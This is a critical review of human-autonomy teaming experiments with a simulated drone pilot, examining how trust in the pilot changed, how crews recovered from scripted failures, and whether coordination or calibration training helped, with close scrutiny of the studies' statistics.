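Determinism, a different measure, shows how far a crew's communication repeats itself. In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke recorded whether each crew member had sent a message in each minute of a mission. They then found the moments when the same state recurred and calculated the share of these recurrences that formed repeated sequences, from 0% (no sequence repeats) to 100% (perfect repetition). For Mission 10, they give 48% for their example of a high-performing crew and 54% for the low-performing one, yet call the better crew "more rigid", although by their definition its communication was less repetitive. The 2018 conference paper on what is probably the same pair calls the better crew more flexible, which fits the numbers, so "rigid" may be a slip. Demir, McNeese and Cooke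 also conclude that more flexible crews overcame more failures. In their earlier experiment with the software pilot, however, crews did best with a moderate amount of stability, and the example of an unstable crew had a determinism of only 34%. A gap of six percentage points between two crews, chosen because one did well and the other badly, cannot establish that flexibility helps a crew recover.

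## Trust in the pilot and between the crew members

In the main experiment, the researchers also asked the students how much they trusted the pilot and each other, because patterns in the chat showed how the students responded to the pilot but not how far they believed it. The students trusted each other more than the pilot, and their trust in the pilot fell between the two sessions. McNeese and colleagues also conclude that low-performing crews had less trust, but the evidence for this is weaker.

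### Trust, reliance and calibration

McNeese and colleagues use D. J. McAllister's 1995 definition of trust between people who work together in organisations. To trust someone is to be confident in that person's words, actions and decisions, and willing to act on them. This confidence can be based on the person's ability, integrity or benevolence.

Trust is an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of relying on someone. In *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust*, a master's thesis from the same laboratory, Bhatti (2021) describes trust as the willingness to take a risk on someone, which precedes actually taking that risk. People with no alternative may rely on a colleague they don't trust. The students had to rely on the pilot for every photograph because they had no flight controls. Distrust could affect only how closely they watched the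 aircraft, how soon they repeated a message and whether they reported the pilot.

A fall in trust can improve calibration, the match between trust and reliability, if people trusted an unreliable agent too much, but it worsens calibration if their trust was already about right. Readers therefore need to know how reliable the pilot was before judging whether a fall in trust is good or bad.

### What the students rated

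Both students rated 25 statements from 1 to 5 at the end of each session, after Missions 4 and 10. The researchers adapted the questionnaire from work by Roger Mayer and his colleagues on trust in organisations. Many statements concern a person's willingness to be vulnerable, for example by admitting a mistake or handing over an important task without being able to monitor it.

Some statements came in two versions, one about the pilot and one about the other student. McNeese and colleagues report significant differences on five of them:

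| Statement (shortened) | Pilot | Other student |
|---|---|---|
| I would not let them influence issues important to me | 3.56 | 2.99 |
| I would let them have complete control over my task | 2.30 | 2.91 |
| I wish I had a good way to keep an eye on them | 4.18 | 3.30 |
| I would give them a critical task even if I could not monitor it | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| I would give them the benefit of the doubt about their motives | 3.21 | 3.76 |

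If higher numbers mean stronger agreement, the students trusted each other more than the pilot on all five. This does not show that people generally trust machines less than humans, because the experimenters made the pilot err nine times and then hijacked it, but scheduled no errors for the students. A human pilot with the same record might have received similar ratings.

The highest rating in the table may reflect a practical need rather than distrust, because the pilot never acknowledged messages and a student might therefore want a better way to keep an eye on it. The statement about motives is also hard to interpret, because a student may not think that software has motives.

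All of this assumes that 5 means "strongly agree", but McNeese and colleagues describe the scale that way in only one of their two descriptions. Demir and colleagues, who analysed the same questionnaire, say that 5 means "strongly disagree". If that is correct, trust in the pilot rose between the sessions. However, a later experiment with different students found that trust fell, so the assumption is probably right.

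### The fall between the two sessions

Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after Mission 4 to 3.54 after Mission 10. McNeese and colleagues do not say which statements this average covers. The average is well above most of the pilot's ratings in the table, so it may come from a more general statement, such as "I trusted the synthetic pilot". They also report that "team trust" fell from 3.24 to 2.35, but do not say how they calculated it.

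McNeese and colleagues describe the difference between the sessions as significant at the 0.05 level, but their table gives a p-value of 0.051. That small discrepancy hardly matters by itself. A more serious problem is that the test averages all 25 statements, some of which express trust and others distrust. A student who loses trust should agree less with the first kind and more with the second, so the changes partly cancel out unless the researchers reverse the scores for the distrustful statements. They do not mention doing so, and their published averages reflect agreement with the statements as originally worded.

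Demir and colleagues avoided this problem with a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer in related ways and gives each person a score for each group. They kept two factors, trust in the pilot and the students' willingness to be vulnerable to each other, which together account for about a third of the variation in the answers. Trust in the pilot fell between the sessions (p = 0.033), while willingness to be vulnerable hardly changed (p = 0.887). This analysis is better evidence of a fall than the original test, but it also casts doubt on the large drop in "team trust", at least if that means trust between the students.

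The two students may not have lost trust equally. Cohen, Demir and colleagues analysed a shorter set of seven statements in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. Photographers' ratings of "I trusted the synthetic pilot" started higher than navigators' and fell significantly to about the same level. Cohen and colleagues suggest that photographers learned more about the pilot because they negotiated with it, whereas navigators mostly just sent it information. This is plausible, but the analysis did not find a significant difference between the roles in how much trust changed. Two groups can easily change by similar amounts even when only one of the changes is significant. Demir and colleagues found no difference between the roles on the broader factor score.

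### What could have caused the fall

In the high-performing crews, the rating for "I enjoyed working with the synthetic agent" fell from 3.19 to 2.55. Between the two ratings, the students faced six more display failures, six more pilot errors and the hijack. They also flew for another four hours, which may have made them tired of a pilot that kept asking questions. With only two ratings, the fall cannot be traced to any one kind of failure.

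Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline in trust to the pilot's errors alone, citing an analysis by Demir and colleagues that did not test what caused the decline. It tested whether trust was associated with the share of failures that crews overcame, and found an association for pilot errors but none for display failures. This fits with students blaming the pilot for its own errors and not for blank screens, but it does not rule out fatigue or the hijack as causes of the decline.

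The hijack's effect on trust could be estimated from the existing data by comparing the nine crews that reported it with the 13 that did not. The students answered the questionnaire before the debriefing, so many in those 13 crews may not have known about it. If trust fell mainly in the nine crews that reported the hijack, the hijack would be the likely cause. If trust fell just as much in the other 13, the earlier errors or the long day would be better explanations. McNeese and colleagues do not report this comparison.

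The later training experiment provides a cleaner starting point, because its students gave their first ratings after Mission 1, when nothing had yet failed. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, compared these ratings with those after Mission 5, when all the failures were over. The questionnaire had 18 statements, nine about each teammate, and the researchers reversed the scores of four so that all pointed in the same direction. Bhatti's thesis lists the averages by training group. Combining them for the 28 crews in the analysis gives:

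| Who rated whom | After Mission 1 | After Mission 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator, the pilot | 3.18 | 3.04 |
| Photographer, the pilot | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| Navigator, the photographer | 3.26 | 3.54 |
| Photographer, the navigator | 3.54 | 3.58 |

Trust in the pilot fell in both roles, and again it fell more among photographers. The students' trust in each other rose or stayed about the same. (In their results section, Bhatti and colleagues write that navigators trusted photographers more in the routine mission than in those with failures. That is probably a slip, since the averages rose in all three training groups, and the researchers themselves conclude that trust between humans tended to increase.)

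Trust in the pilot and trust between crew members moved in different directions, whereas fatigue or boredom with the questionnaire should have lowered both. Something about the pilot in particular must therefore have disappointed the students, and its errors are the obvious explanation. However, no crew flew five missions with a pilot that worked properly, so some of the fall in trust may come from the pilot's ordinary slowness and limited vocabulary.

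Cohen and colleagues describe a theory that would also predict these directions. According to the theory, people first judge other people on their short-term reliability and gradually develop a more stable faith in them. With machines they start with faith, perhaps because they expect new technology to work well, and base their trust more on reliability as they gain experience. The navigators' first ratings in the training experiment fit this quite well, because after one mission they trusted the pilot almost as much as they trusted the photographer. The photographers' ratings fit less well, because they already trusted the navigator more than the pilot.

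### A loss of trust or better calibration

McNeese and colleagues call the fall in trust ratings a loss of trust and ask what might prevent it. Cohen and colleagues think the students were calibrating their view of the pilot as they noticed its failures. Either description could fit the ratings, depending on how reliable the pilot was and how much the students trusted it at first.

The schedule gives a rough idea of the pilot's reliability. In the first session, it made three errors over four missions of 11 or 12 targets each. If a crew reached every target, the pilot erred at 6% or 7% of them. In the second session, the six errors and the hijack came to about 9% of the targets, including the 20 in the last mission. The pilot therefore became only slightly less reliable, so the students had little reason to trust it less by Mission 10 unless they had trusted it too much after Mission 4. In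 that case, the later fall in trust may have been a correction.

The ratings cannot establish which is true, because no answer on a five-point scale corresponds to a pilot that is right 93% of the time. The severity of the errors also matters. Flying towards enemy territory while denying it is much worse than leaving a target early, and doing so once could justify a large loss of trust in a pilot that had otherwise done well.

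A better test of calibration would be whether students questioned the pilot when it was wrong and believed it when it was right. The main experiment's results are not encouraging on this test, because crews overcame fewer pilot errors as the missions went on, although more suspicious students should have noticed them sooner. However, the fixed order of the failures may have hidden an improvement.

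However, Demir and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Grimm and colleagues in which trust in the pilot fell in high-performing crews and stayed about constant in low-performing ones. If high-performing crews did lose more trust, it may be because they paid more attention to the pilot's mistakes. But McNeese and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much their ratings changed.

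Demir and colleagues also tested whether a particular level of trust was associated with recovery. They found a curved relationship, which Bhatti and colleagues summarise as recovery being best at moderate trust and worse with too little or too much. This is plausible, because a student who trusts the pilot completely may not check whether it has understood, while one who has given up on it may not bother to send a third correction.

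The result is fragile, however. The model explains 12% of the variation in recovery from pilot errors, with a p-value just under 0.05. Demir and colleagues assumed that its 84 observations were independent, but most students appear twice and the two members of a crew share a recovery rate. With 22 crews and two sessions, there were at most 44 separate recovery rates, and the same 12% would not have been significant with only 44 observations. The recovery rates were also coarse, since each crew faced just three pilot errors in the first session.

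### Did weak crews trust less?

McNeese and colleagues compared trust in the low-, medium- and high-performing crews. Averaged over all the statements, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.715). The pattern of answers across statements did differ (p = 0.002), so the researchers went on to compare the groups one statement at a time. These are the six on which they report differences:

| Statement (shortened) | Low | Medium | High |
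|---|---|---|---|
| I would not let the other student influence important issues | 3.50 | 2.88 | 2.58 |
| I wish I had a good way to keep an eye on the other student | 4.00 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| I would tell the pilot about my mistakes | 3.31 | 4.35 | 3.79 |
| I would tell the other student about my mistakes | 3.50 | 4.30 | 4.33 |
| I would share an unpopular opinion with the other student | 3.25 | 4.05 | 3.83 |
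| I would speak freely to the other student about a problem I helped cause | 3.81 | 4.60 | 4.13 |

The first two statements express distrust and the other four express trust, so low performers gave the least trusting answer to all six. The overall test may not have detected this because distrust and trust ratings offset each other when averaged together. The plain average of the six rows is 3.56 for low performers and 3.53 for high performers, but after reversing the first two rows, the averages are 3.06 and 3.83. The nonsignificant overall result is therefore poor evidence that the groups had equal trust.

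The individual comparisons are poor evidence that the groups differed. Comparing three pairs of groups on 25 statements gives 75 possible comparisons, and about four of these should reach the 0.05 level by chance. McNeese and colleagues mark about seven as significant, using a method that does not correct for the number of comparisons. Some of the differences may well be real, but it is hard to know which.

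Their conclusions also go further than the table supports. They write that low performers trusted the pilot less than both other groups, but only one of the six statements concerns the pilot, and on that one the difference between low and high performers is not marked as significant. The full wording of this statement is also confusing, because it seems to combine admitting mistakes with handing over a critical task to a pilot one cannot monitor, which are separate statements elsewhere in the questionnaire. The claim that medium performers had trust problems with each other is based on their wish to keep an eye on the other student, but on the last three statements in the table they were about as trusting as the high performers or more so.

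The weak crews' problem may have been between the two students, since five of the six differences concern the other student rather than the pilot. If those students hesitated to admit mistakes, a photographer who had misread a screen might not have told the navigator, which would have made a display failure harder to fix. The chat logs could show whether this happened.

The journal article *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) repeats the three main conclusions: low performers trusted the pilot less, trust fell over time in all groups, and there was less trust between humans in the low and medium groups. The article appears to use the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

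### Which came first

Low trust could make a crew perform badly. Students who don't trust the pilot may spend time checking on it, and those who don't trust each other may keep quiet about problems. In the discussion of their first paper, McNeese and colleagues write that "low trust causes team performance issues", but they later say it is an open question whether low trust causes poor performance or results from it. Their journal article reports only that trust is associated with performance, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

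It is at least as plausible that low scores reduced trust as that low trust reduced scores. The members of a weak crew had seen four disappointing scores before they first rated their trust, and they may have blamed the pilot or each other. The link between trust and recovery from pilot errors has the same problem, because the students rated their trust after the session in which the errors happened. A student who had just watched the pilot ignore three corrections had good reason to trust it less.

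Trust and performance could also have a common cause. A student who types slowly or misunderstands the task will lower the crew's score and may also frustrate the other student. If the experimenter played the pilot less well in some missions, those crews would have scored lower and had more reason to distrust the pilot.

To test the direction of causation, the researchers could have asked about trust after Mission 1, before any failures, and checked whether the answers predicted recovery later. Ratings were collected at the right time in the training experiment. Even then, a prediction would not prove that trust was the cause, since capable students might both trust their teammates and perform well. Deliberately changing trust in some crews would give stronger evidence, for example by telling them how often the pilot makes mistakes. Johnson and colleagues came close by training a third of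 their crews in trust calibration.

### Estimating trust from the chat

Questionnaires measure trust only at the moments when people fill them in. Bhatti points out that asking more often would interrupt the work, and that the wording of the questions can raise or lower the scores. Several researchers in the laboratory therefore looked for signs of trust in the chat, which they could follow minute by minute.

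Cohen and colleagues analysed the observers' coding of messages that treated the pilot as a person ("he", "please") or as a thing ("it", "the synthetic agent"). The two observers agreed fairly well on object-like wording but less well on human-like wording. Neither was common, since the sample messages on the instruction sheets contained no such wording.

Overall tests showed no significant difference between missions or between the two kinds of wording. Cohen and colleagues still compared individual missions. Students used less human-like wording in Missions 8 and 9 than in Mission 2, and object-like wording increased from Mission 1 to Mission 4 and again by Mission 10. The researchers think these differences may reflect the same change as the fall in trust. However, ten missions give 45 pairs for each kind of wording, so four or five of the 90 comparisons should be significant by chance.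 They report seven significant differences and describe the analysis as exploratory.

In Mission 10, both kinds of wording increased sharply, so it is hard to use either as a gauge of trust. If "it" signals less trust and "he" signals more, the hijack would have both lowered and raised trust. A simpler explanation is that the students had more to say about the pilot. Cohen and colleagues describe how the hijacked pilot could claim to be following a correction while still flying towards the enemy. A student warning a crewmate about this has to refer to the pilot, whereas a routine message about altitude needs no pronoun.

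Bhatti and colleagues looked at how often crew members volunteered information, because they expected people to trust a teammate who tells them what they need to know before they ask. In the training experiment, students volunteered more during the missions with failures, and their trust in each other also tended to rise. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that the two are associated, but add that either could cause the other.

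Trust and volunteering both increased between the same two ratings, but this is weak evidence of a link because many other things changed over those missions. Bhatti's thesis includes a more useful test, of whether students who volunteered more were trusted more. The correlations were small (−0.02 and 0.06 for navigators, 0.17 for photographers), and none was significant. In a more complex model, photographers' trust was related to how much navigators volunteered during the missions with failures, but the model explained only 11% of the variation in trust. Bhatti considers the hypothesis supported for pairs of humans, which seems too generous given the correlations.

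The pilot's script did not allow it to volunteer anything, so the experiment could not show whether teammates trust an agent more when it anticipates their needs, which is what a designer would most want to know. Bhatti and colleagues also acknowledge that some messages they counted as anticipation may have been reactions to a failure the student had already noticed.

Demir and colleagues used only the timing of messages to measure how often the same combination of senders recurred from minute to minute. Crews with more recurrence trusted the pilot more but overcame fewer of its errors. Demir and colleagues suggest that trust could be measured objectively in this way, but their model explained only 16% of the variation in trust, which is too little to estimate how much a particular student trusts the pilot.

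The timing measures may also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Demir and colleagues report that in Mission 10, repeated sequences made up 56% of the recurrences for one strong crew and 51% for one weak crew, so the strong crew was more repetitive. The figures in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* show the opposite for what appear to be the same two crews.

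Researchers are still working on the questionnaires too. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from the concern that existing surveys, developed for human teams or for automation, may miss what is specific to teams with autonomous agents. The Arizona questionnaire, for example, asks whether a student would give the pilot the benefit of the doubt about its motives, but a crew facing a possible hijack needs to judge whether to believe the pilot's report of where it is flying.

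## Training crews for failures

The students in the main experiment had to work out during the missions how to deal with a failing pilot. In the training experiment, Johnson and colleagues used thirty new crews to test two ways of preparing crews for such failures. One aimed to make crew members pass on information sooner, and the other aimed to give them realistic expectations of the pilot. A hidden experimenter again played the pilot.

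Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019), in *Effective Team Interaction for Adaptive Training and Situation Awareness*, had already suggested further experiments on team training. To decide what to teach, Johnson and colleagues reviewed the three most effective and three least effective crews of the main experiment. Display failures seemed to require sharing information quickly between screens, while the pilot's errors seemed to require persistence. They reasoned that persistence depends on calibrated trust, because a student has to doubt the pilot enough to notice its errors but not so much as to give up on it.

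The researchers based their predictions about training on six crews chosen for their extreme results, which is weak evidence for designing a training programme. They predicted that coordination training would help crews with display failures and that calibration training would help them with the simulated pilot's errors, but neither prediction came true.

### What each training consisted of

All 60 participants had 30 minutes of slides, followed by a 40-minute training mission in which a researcher guided them through their tasks. Ten crews received each version:

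| | Control | Coordination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | Basic tasks, plus filler | Who has which information, with encouragement to share it | The pilot is still in development and makes mistakes, so be persistent |
| Pilot's delay before sending or requesting target information | 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Added to the training mission | Nothing | Faster follow-up messages | A staged delay in the pilot's replies, with advice to resend |

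The coordination training imitated the trained experimenter who had been compared with the software pilot. That experimenter had flown every mission. Johnson and colleagues wanted to know whether a single mission with such a pilot would change how the other two crew members worked afterwards. They expected it to do so through entrainment, one member's influence on how the others communicate.

In an invented example, the aircraft is approaching H-area and the navigator has not sent the speed limits. In the control training, the pilot asks for them after 60 seconds. In the coordination training, it asks after 20 seconds, both at this target and at the next two. A navigator who is repeatedly asked early may start sending the limits before the pilot asks. If the habit lasts, the pilot will also get the limits early in later missions, when it again waits 60 seconds before asking.

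The calibration training was meant to lower the students' expectations of the pilot in advance. During the training mission, the pilot was slow to respond, and the researcher told the students to resend the message because the pilot "may be experiencing a malfunction". The students thus heard that the pilot was unreliable, saw a mild example and practised resending a message.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the effects of coordination training to entrainment, but the slides could also have caused them. The slides showed the students which figures each crew member could see, which is useful when a screen goes blank, and directly encouraged them to share information. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed another group with the same slides and an ordinary pilot. The difference matters in practice because adding slides to a course is easier than building a pilot that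 teaches by example.

### Five missions, with each failure once

The crews flew five 40-minute missions on the same day, with 11 to 13 targets in each. Apart from the first mission, each contained two failures:

| Mission | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Photographer's status display | Full misunderstanding |
| 3 | Pilot's status display | Partial misunderstanding |
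| 4 | Hybrid (lost readings and early departure) | Photographer's messages to the pilot blocked |
| 5 | Screens shut down one after another | Hijack |

Johnson and colleagues excluded the hybrid failure from their analysis because it belonged to both categories. They counted the hijack as an autonomy failure, which left four automation failures and three autonomy failures. No failure occurred twice, so the crews could not repeat a solution from an earlier mission, as they often could in the main experiment.

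This probably explains why success with automation failures fell between Missions 2 and 4 (χ² = 9.53, p = 0.002), whereas it had risen with experience in the main experiment. In Mission 4, for example, the photographer had to send everything for the pilot through the navigator, which nobody had needed to do before.

### What the training changed

The researchers measured how many failures the crews overcame, how efficiently they processed targets, how they communicated and how much they trusted the pilot. They measured communication with the anticipation ratio, the number of times crew members offered information divided by the number of times they requested it.

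| Outcome | Difference among the three trainings | Coordination against control | Calibration against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failures overcome | p = 0.853 | No difference found | No difference found |
| Autonomy failures overcome | p = 0.036 | Better (p = 0.024) | No improvement found |
| Target processing efficiency | p = 0.041 | Better (p = 0.007) | p = 0.173 |
| Anticipation ratio | p = 0.016 | Higher (p = 0.030) | p = 0.517 |
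| "I trusted the pilot", after Mission 5 | p = 0.006 | p = 0.164 | Higher (p = 0.002) |

Coordination training thus helped crews handle the pilot's errors but had no measurable effect on how they handled automation failures, even though it was designed only for the latter. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the kind of coordination each failure required. When a channel was blocked, the crew had to be flexible and find a new route for its messages, but the training had only taught crews to complete the usual sequence of messages at a target faster. They could still use that sequence to get past a misunderstanding.

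This explanation makes sense, and it suggests that the crews may have corrected some errors without recognising them. A photographer who habitually repeats the required altitude may clear up a misunderstanding without noticing that the aircraft is at the wrong height. But the explanation came after the results, so it needs a separate test.

Perturbation training might suit the automation failures better. Instructors deliberately disrupt a crew's routine so that its members practise finding new ways to coordinate. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which this training prepared all-human teams for unfamiliar conditions, but they chose not to use it because they wanted to see what the pilot's behaviour alone could achieve.

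### Offering more without asking less

The same research group had published a first analysis a year earlier, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2020). In that study, coordination-trained crews offered information more often than the other two groups, but the difference seemed to shrink over time. All three groups requested information at about the same rate, which fell as the missions went on. Coordination-trained crews were also more likely to overcome failures that the researchers attributed to the agent's cognitive capacities.

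Those failures are presumably the two misunderstandings. If so, the advantage of coordination training did not depend on the hijack, which the 2021 paper counts with the misunderstandings. But the analysis appears to use the same 30 crews, so it does not independently confirm the later result.

The anticipation ratio can rise because people offer more information or because they request less, and requesting less could be harmful. Harrison and colleagues, who hoped their findings would inform training, consider requests particularly important during failures. A course that rewarded a high ratio might discourage students from asking questions. Coordination training seems to have avoided this problem, since the trained crews offered more information than the other crews without requesting less.

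The two papers give different impressions of how long the effect lasted. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues described it as lasting, and they found no significant change between missions in the anticipation ratio gap (p = 0.131). But with ten crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gradual decline. They also use "lasting" to mean only until the end of the same day, after three hours and 20 minutes of flying.

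### Steadier trust without better recovery

In the calibration group, agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" stayed about the same between Mission 1 and Mission 5. Trust changed differently in the three groups (p = 0.005), and by the end the calibration group trusted the pilot more than the coordination group (p = 0.049) or the control group. The researchers conclude that the warning prepared students for the errors and so reduced the damage to their trust.

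A longer questionnaire, with eight statements about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence, did not confirm this. Changes in the three groups' answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.214). Johnson and colleagues suggest that the training may have changed the students' general impression of the pilot but not their view of these qualities. Answers to a single statement are also easily influenced by what the experimenters seem to want, and this group's researcher had spent part of the morning explaining the pilot's lapses and encouraging patience.

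Trust can also stay steady without being calibrated. If the warning had lowered expectations, the calibration group should have trusted the pilot less than the others at the start, but Johnson and colleagues report a difference between the groups only after Mission 5. By then the pilot had misunderstood two messages, left a target early and flown towards the enemy. Students who still trusted it as much as before may have judged it correctly from the beginning, or they may have learned to excuse its errors. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, which proposes a framework for such teams, notes that trust can fall sharply after an AI error but that obvious errors can also help people calibrate. The staged delay was not very obvious, and a training mission in which the pilot flew at the wrong altitude might have taught the students more about what to look for.

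Any effect the training had on trust did not help crews recover from failures. The coordination group ended with less trust in the pilot than the calibration group, but it was the only group to overcome more of the pilot's errors than the control group. An instructor who judged the two courses by a trust questionnaire would have picked calibration, even though coordination training helped crews overcome more failures.

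The experiment is good evidence that steadier trust is not enough for better recovery, but weaker evidence that coordination training is better than calibration training. The researchers compared the coordination group's recovery only with the control group's, and do not report whether it overcame significantly more errors than the calibration group. The coordination and calibration groups also did not differ significantly in target processing efficiency (p = 0.160).

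The task may also have limited how much calibration could help, because the students had to rely on the pilot whether or not they trusted it. Johnson and colleagues think calibrated trust would matter more where people can choose whether to rely on the agent. The Georgia simulator would be a fairer test of calibration training because participants could override the automated pilot.

Trust and reliance can also differ in other tasks. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, describes people who rely on an AI system without trusting it, for example out of obedience to authority. It also cites a study in which assertive wording made people rely more on an AI without trusting it more, although another study found no direct effect on reliance. The review concludes that calibrating trust is only one way to achieve appropriate reliance.

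### The hijack in the training experiment

In the final mission, the hijack lasted up to ten minutes, and a student again had to report it to intelligence. Johnson and colleagues also list returning to course and taking a good photograph as part of the solution, whereas in the main experiment the report ended the mission. A success rate from this experiment would therefore not be directly comparable with the earlier 41%.

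The researchers do not report how often crews stopped the hijack, either overall or by training group. They did test whether success with autonomy failures varied by mission, and found no significant difference (p = 0.300). Each of the three autonomy failures came in a different mission, so this test also compared the hijack with the two misunderstandings. In the main experiment, crews had stopped the hijack clearly less often than they overcame the pilot's errors. The gap may have been smaller this time, perhaps because these crews had met fewer harmless errors or because the hijack mission was no busier than the others. But each failure happened only once per crew, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

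Combining the results for the hijack and the two misunderstandings could also have hidden an effect of calibration training. The training taught crews to expect malfunctions and keep resending messages, which suits a misunderstanding but not a hijack. If it raised success rates for the misunderstandings and lowered them for the hijack, the combined rate would change little. The researchers have the data to check this by reporting a separate success rate for each of the three failures.

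### How far the results can be trusted

The researchers randomly assigned crews to their training, so this experiment supports causal claims better than the main experiment's comparisons of strong and weak crews. But the groups were small. Before the experiment, the researchers had calculated that 27 crews would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed smaller effects.

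Small numbers also make a positive result fragile. Each group made 30 attempts to overcome autonomy failures, three by each of its ten crews. Suppose, using invented counts, that the coordination group had succeeded 25 times and the control group 17. If the attempts were independent, a simple chi-squared test would give χ² = 5.08, the same value that the researchers obtained from their more complicated model. With one fewer success in the coordination group, the p-value would rise from 0.024 to 0.052.

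The improvement in target processing efficiency is probably very small. Johnson and colleagues first give the share of variation that the training explains as 0.07, or 7%, but this does not match their own test. The share follows from the test statistic, F = 3.20, and its two degrees of freedom, 2 and 934:

(2 × 3.20) / (2 × 3.20 + 934) ≈ 0.007

That is less than 1%, and the follow-up test also gives about 1%. The 934 degrees of freedom are also a problem, because they suggest that the analysis treated every target as an independent observation. A slow crew is slow at many targets, so the 30 crews supplied much less independent information than 934 degrees of freedom imply, and the true p-value is probably higher than 0.041.

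The number of outcomes is another reason for caution. The researchers ran six main tests of the training: two on failures, one each on efficiency and communication, and two on trust. A strict correction for six tests would require p-values below about 0.008. Only one result would pass, the difference between training groups in how their answers to "I trusted the pilot" changed, and the longer questionnaire did not support it. The correction is harsh because several outcomes are related, and the results for coordination training point in a consistent direction. Those results are promising, but a second experiment could well fail to reproduce them.

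The experimenters may also have influenced the results unintentionally. Whoever played the pilot in the training mission had to know which training the crew was receiving. If the same person flew the later missions, knowing this could have affected how readily they pretended to understand a correction. Johnson and colleagues do not describe any attempt to keep the pilot or the observers unaware of the crews' training.

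The participants were all young people recruited in and around one university. Grimm and colleagues report that 52 of the 60 were men and seven were women, whereas the main experiment had a nearly even mix. A professional crew that already shares information promptly might gain less from coordination training. It might also need the effects of training to last for months, while these participants faced their first failures within hours. The laboratory could have brought the crews back after a week or two, as it did in the main experiment, to see how much of the training's effect remained.

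The pilot's good example came from a skilled person, and it is unclear whether software could provide it. Part of it looks easy to program, because shortening a waiting time from 60 to 20 seconds takes one change. But the pilot also had to understand the chat well enough to know which details were still missing. Software that asked for information it had already received would set a bad example for the crew, and might look like the pilot in a full misunderstanding.

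### A second look at the same crews

Grimm and colleagues expected faster reorganisation to go with better performance, and they also tested whether training affected this link. They predicted that the link would be stronger during automation failures in the coordination group and during autonomy failures in the calibration group.

During automation failures, coordination-trained crews whose communication settled more slowly had better mission scores (correlations of 0.56 to 0.64), contrary to the prediction. In the calibration group, faster change was associated with success only during automation failures (−0.67), not during the pilot's errors. The total amount of reorganisation did not differ significantly between the training groups.

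Grimm and colleagues still conclude that coordination-trained crews appear more resilient, because they found relationships between speed and performance for both kinds of failure. This does not follow, because a correlation within a group shows only whether its faster crews did better than its slower ones. A course that made every crew equally fast would leave no such correlation. To find out which training made crews more resilient, the researchers would have to compare the groups' recovery times.

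### Newer work on training

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new crews. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, calls human-centred training underexplored and finds that many studies of transparency and trust calibration propose concepts without testing them. It also describes a study of control, coordination and calibration training, apparently this one, in which coordination training improved trust but did not lead to better performance than control training. Johnson and colleagues reported nearly the reverse, that calibration training steadied trust and coordination training improved performance, so readers who rely only on the survey would draw the wrong practical lesson.

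*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) is the closest recent experiment. A model card is a short document describing what an AI system can do and where it fails. The researchers gave participants one of three kinds of introduction to an AI teammate before four rounds of a reconnaissance task, and compared the effects on performance, strategy and situational awareness. They also asked which information about the agent was most valuable to its human partner. They argue that people can assume their human teammates think and behave roughly as they do, but cannot assume this of an AI, so training has to make up for the difference.

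The Arizona calibration training told students that the pilot made mistakes but little about which ones to expect. Johnson and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can make better use of an algorithm when they can predict how it behaves under particular conditions. A drone crew might learn, for example, that the pilot sometimes applies an altitude to the wrong target, and that they can catch this by checking the altitude reading. Johnson and colleagues also recommend combining coordination and calibration training, and adding perturbation training and cross-training, in which crew members learn each other's jobs. An experiment could compare four groups of crews, given coordination training, calibration training, both or neither, to test whether knowing the pilot's weaknesses helps more when a crew is also in the habit of speaking up.
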